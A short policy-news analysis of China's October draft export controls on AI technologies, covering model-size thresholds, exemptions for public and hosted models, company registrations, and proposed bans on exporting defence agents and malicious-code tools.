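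On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft excludes technology that is already public and hosted access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also offers simplified licences for open-source exports. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which gave the thresholds for large models as more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten most capable. Companies already have to register some transfers while the rules are in draft. The account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open release.

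The draft does not look likely to end open models. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, almost three weeks after the proposal, although the model's 2.8 trillion weights put it above the size threshold. But the draft would give Beijing a procedure for refusing a release, which it could use quickly if a model worried it.

Stricter parts of the draft would ban exports of AI agents built mainly for defence, according to Stan, and of technology for generating malicious code, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). States without good engineers would lose access to finished agents, the form of help they need most, while states with good engineers could still download a general Chinese model and build their own military agents around it.
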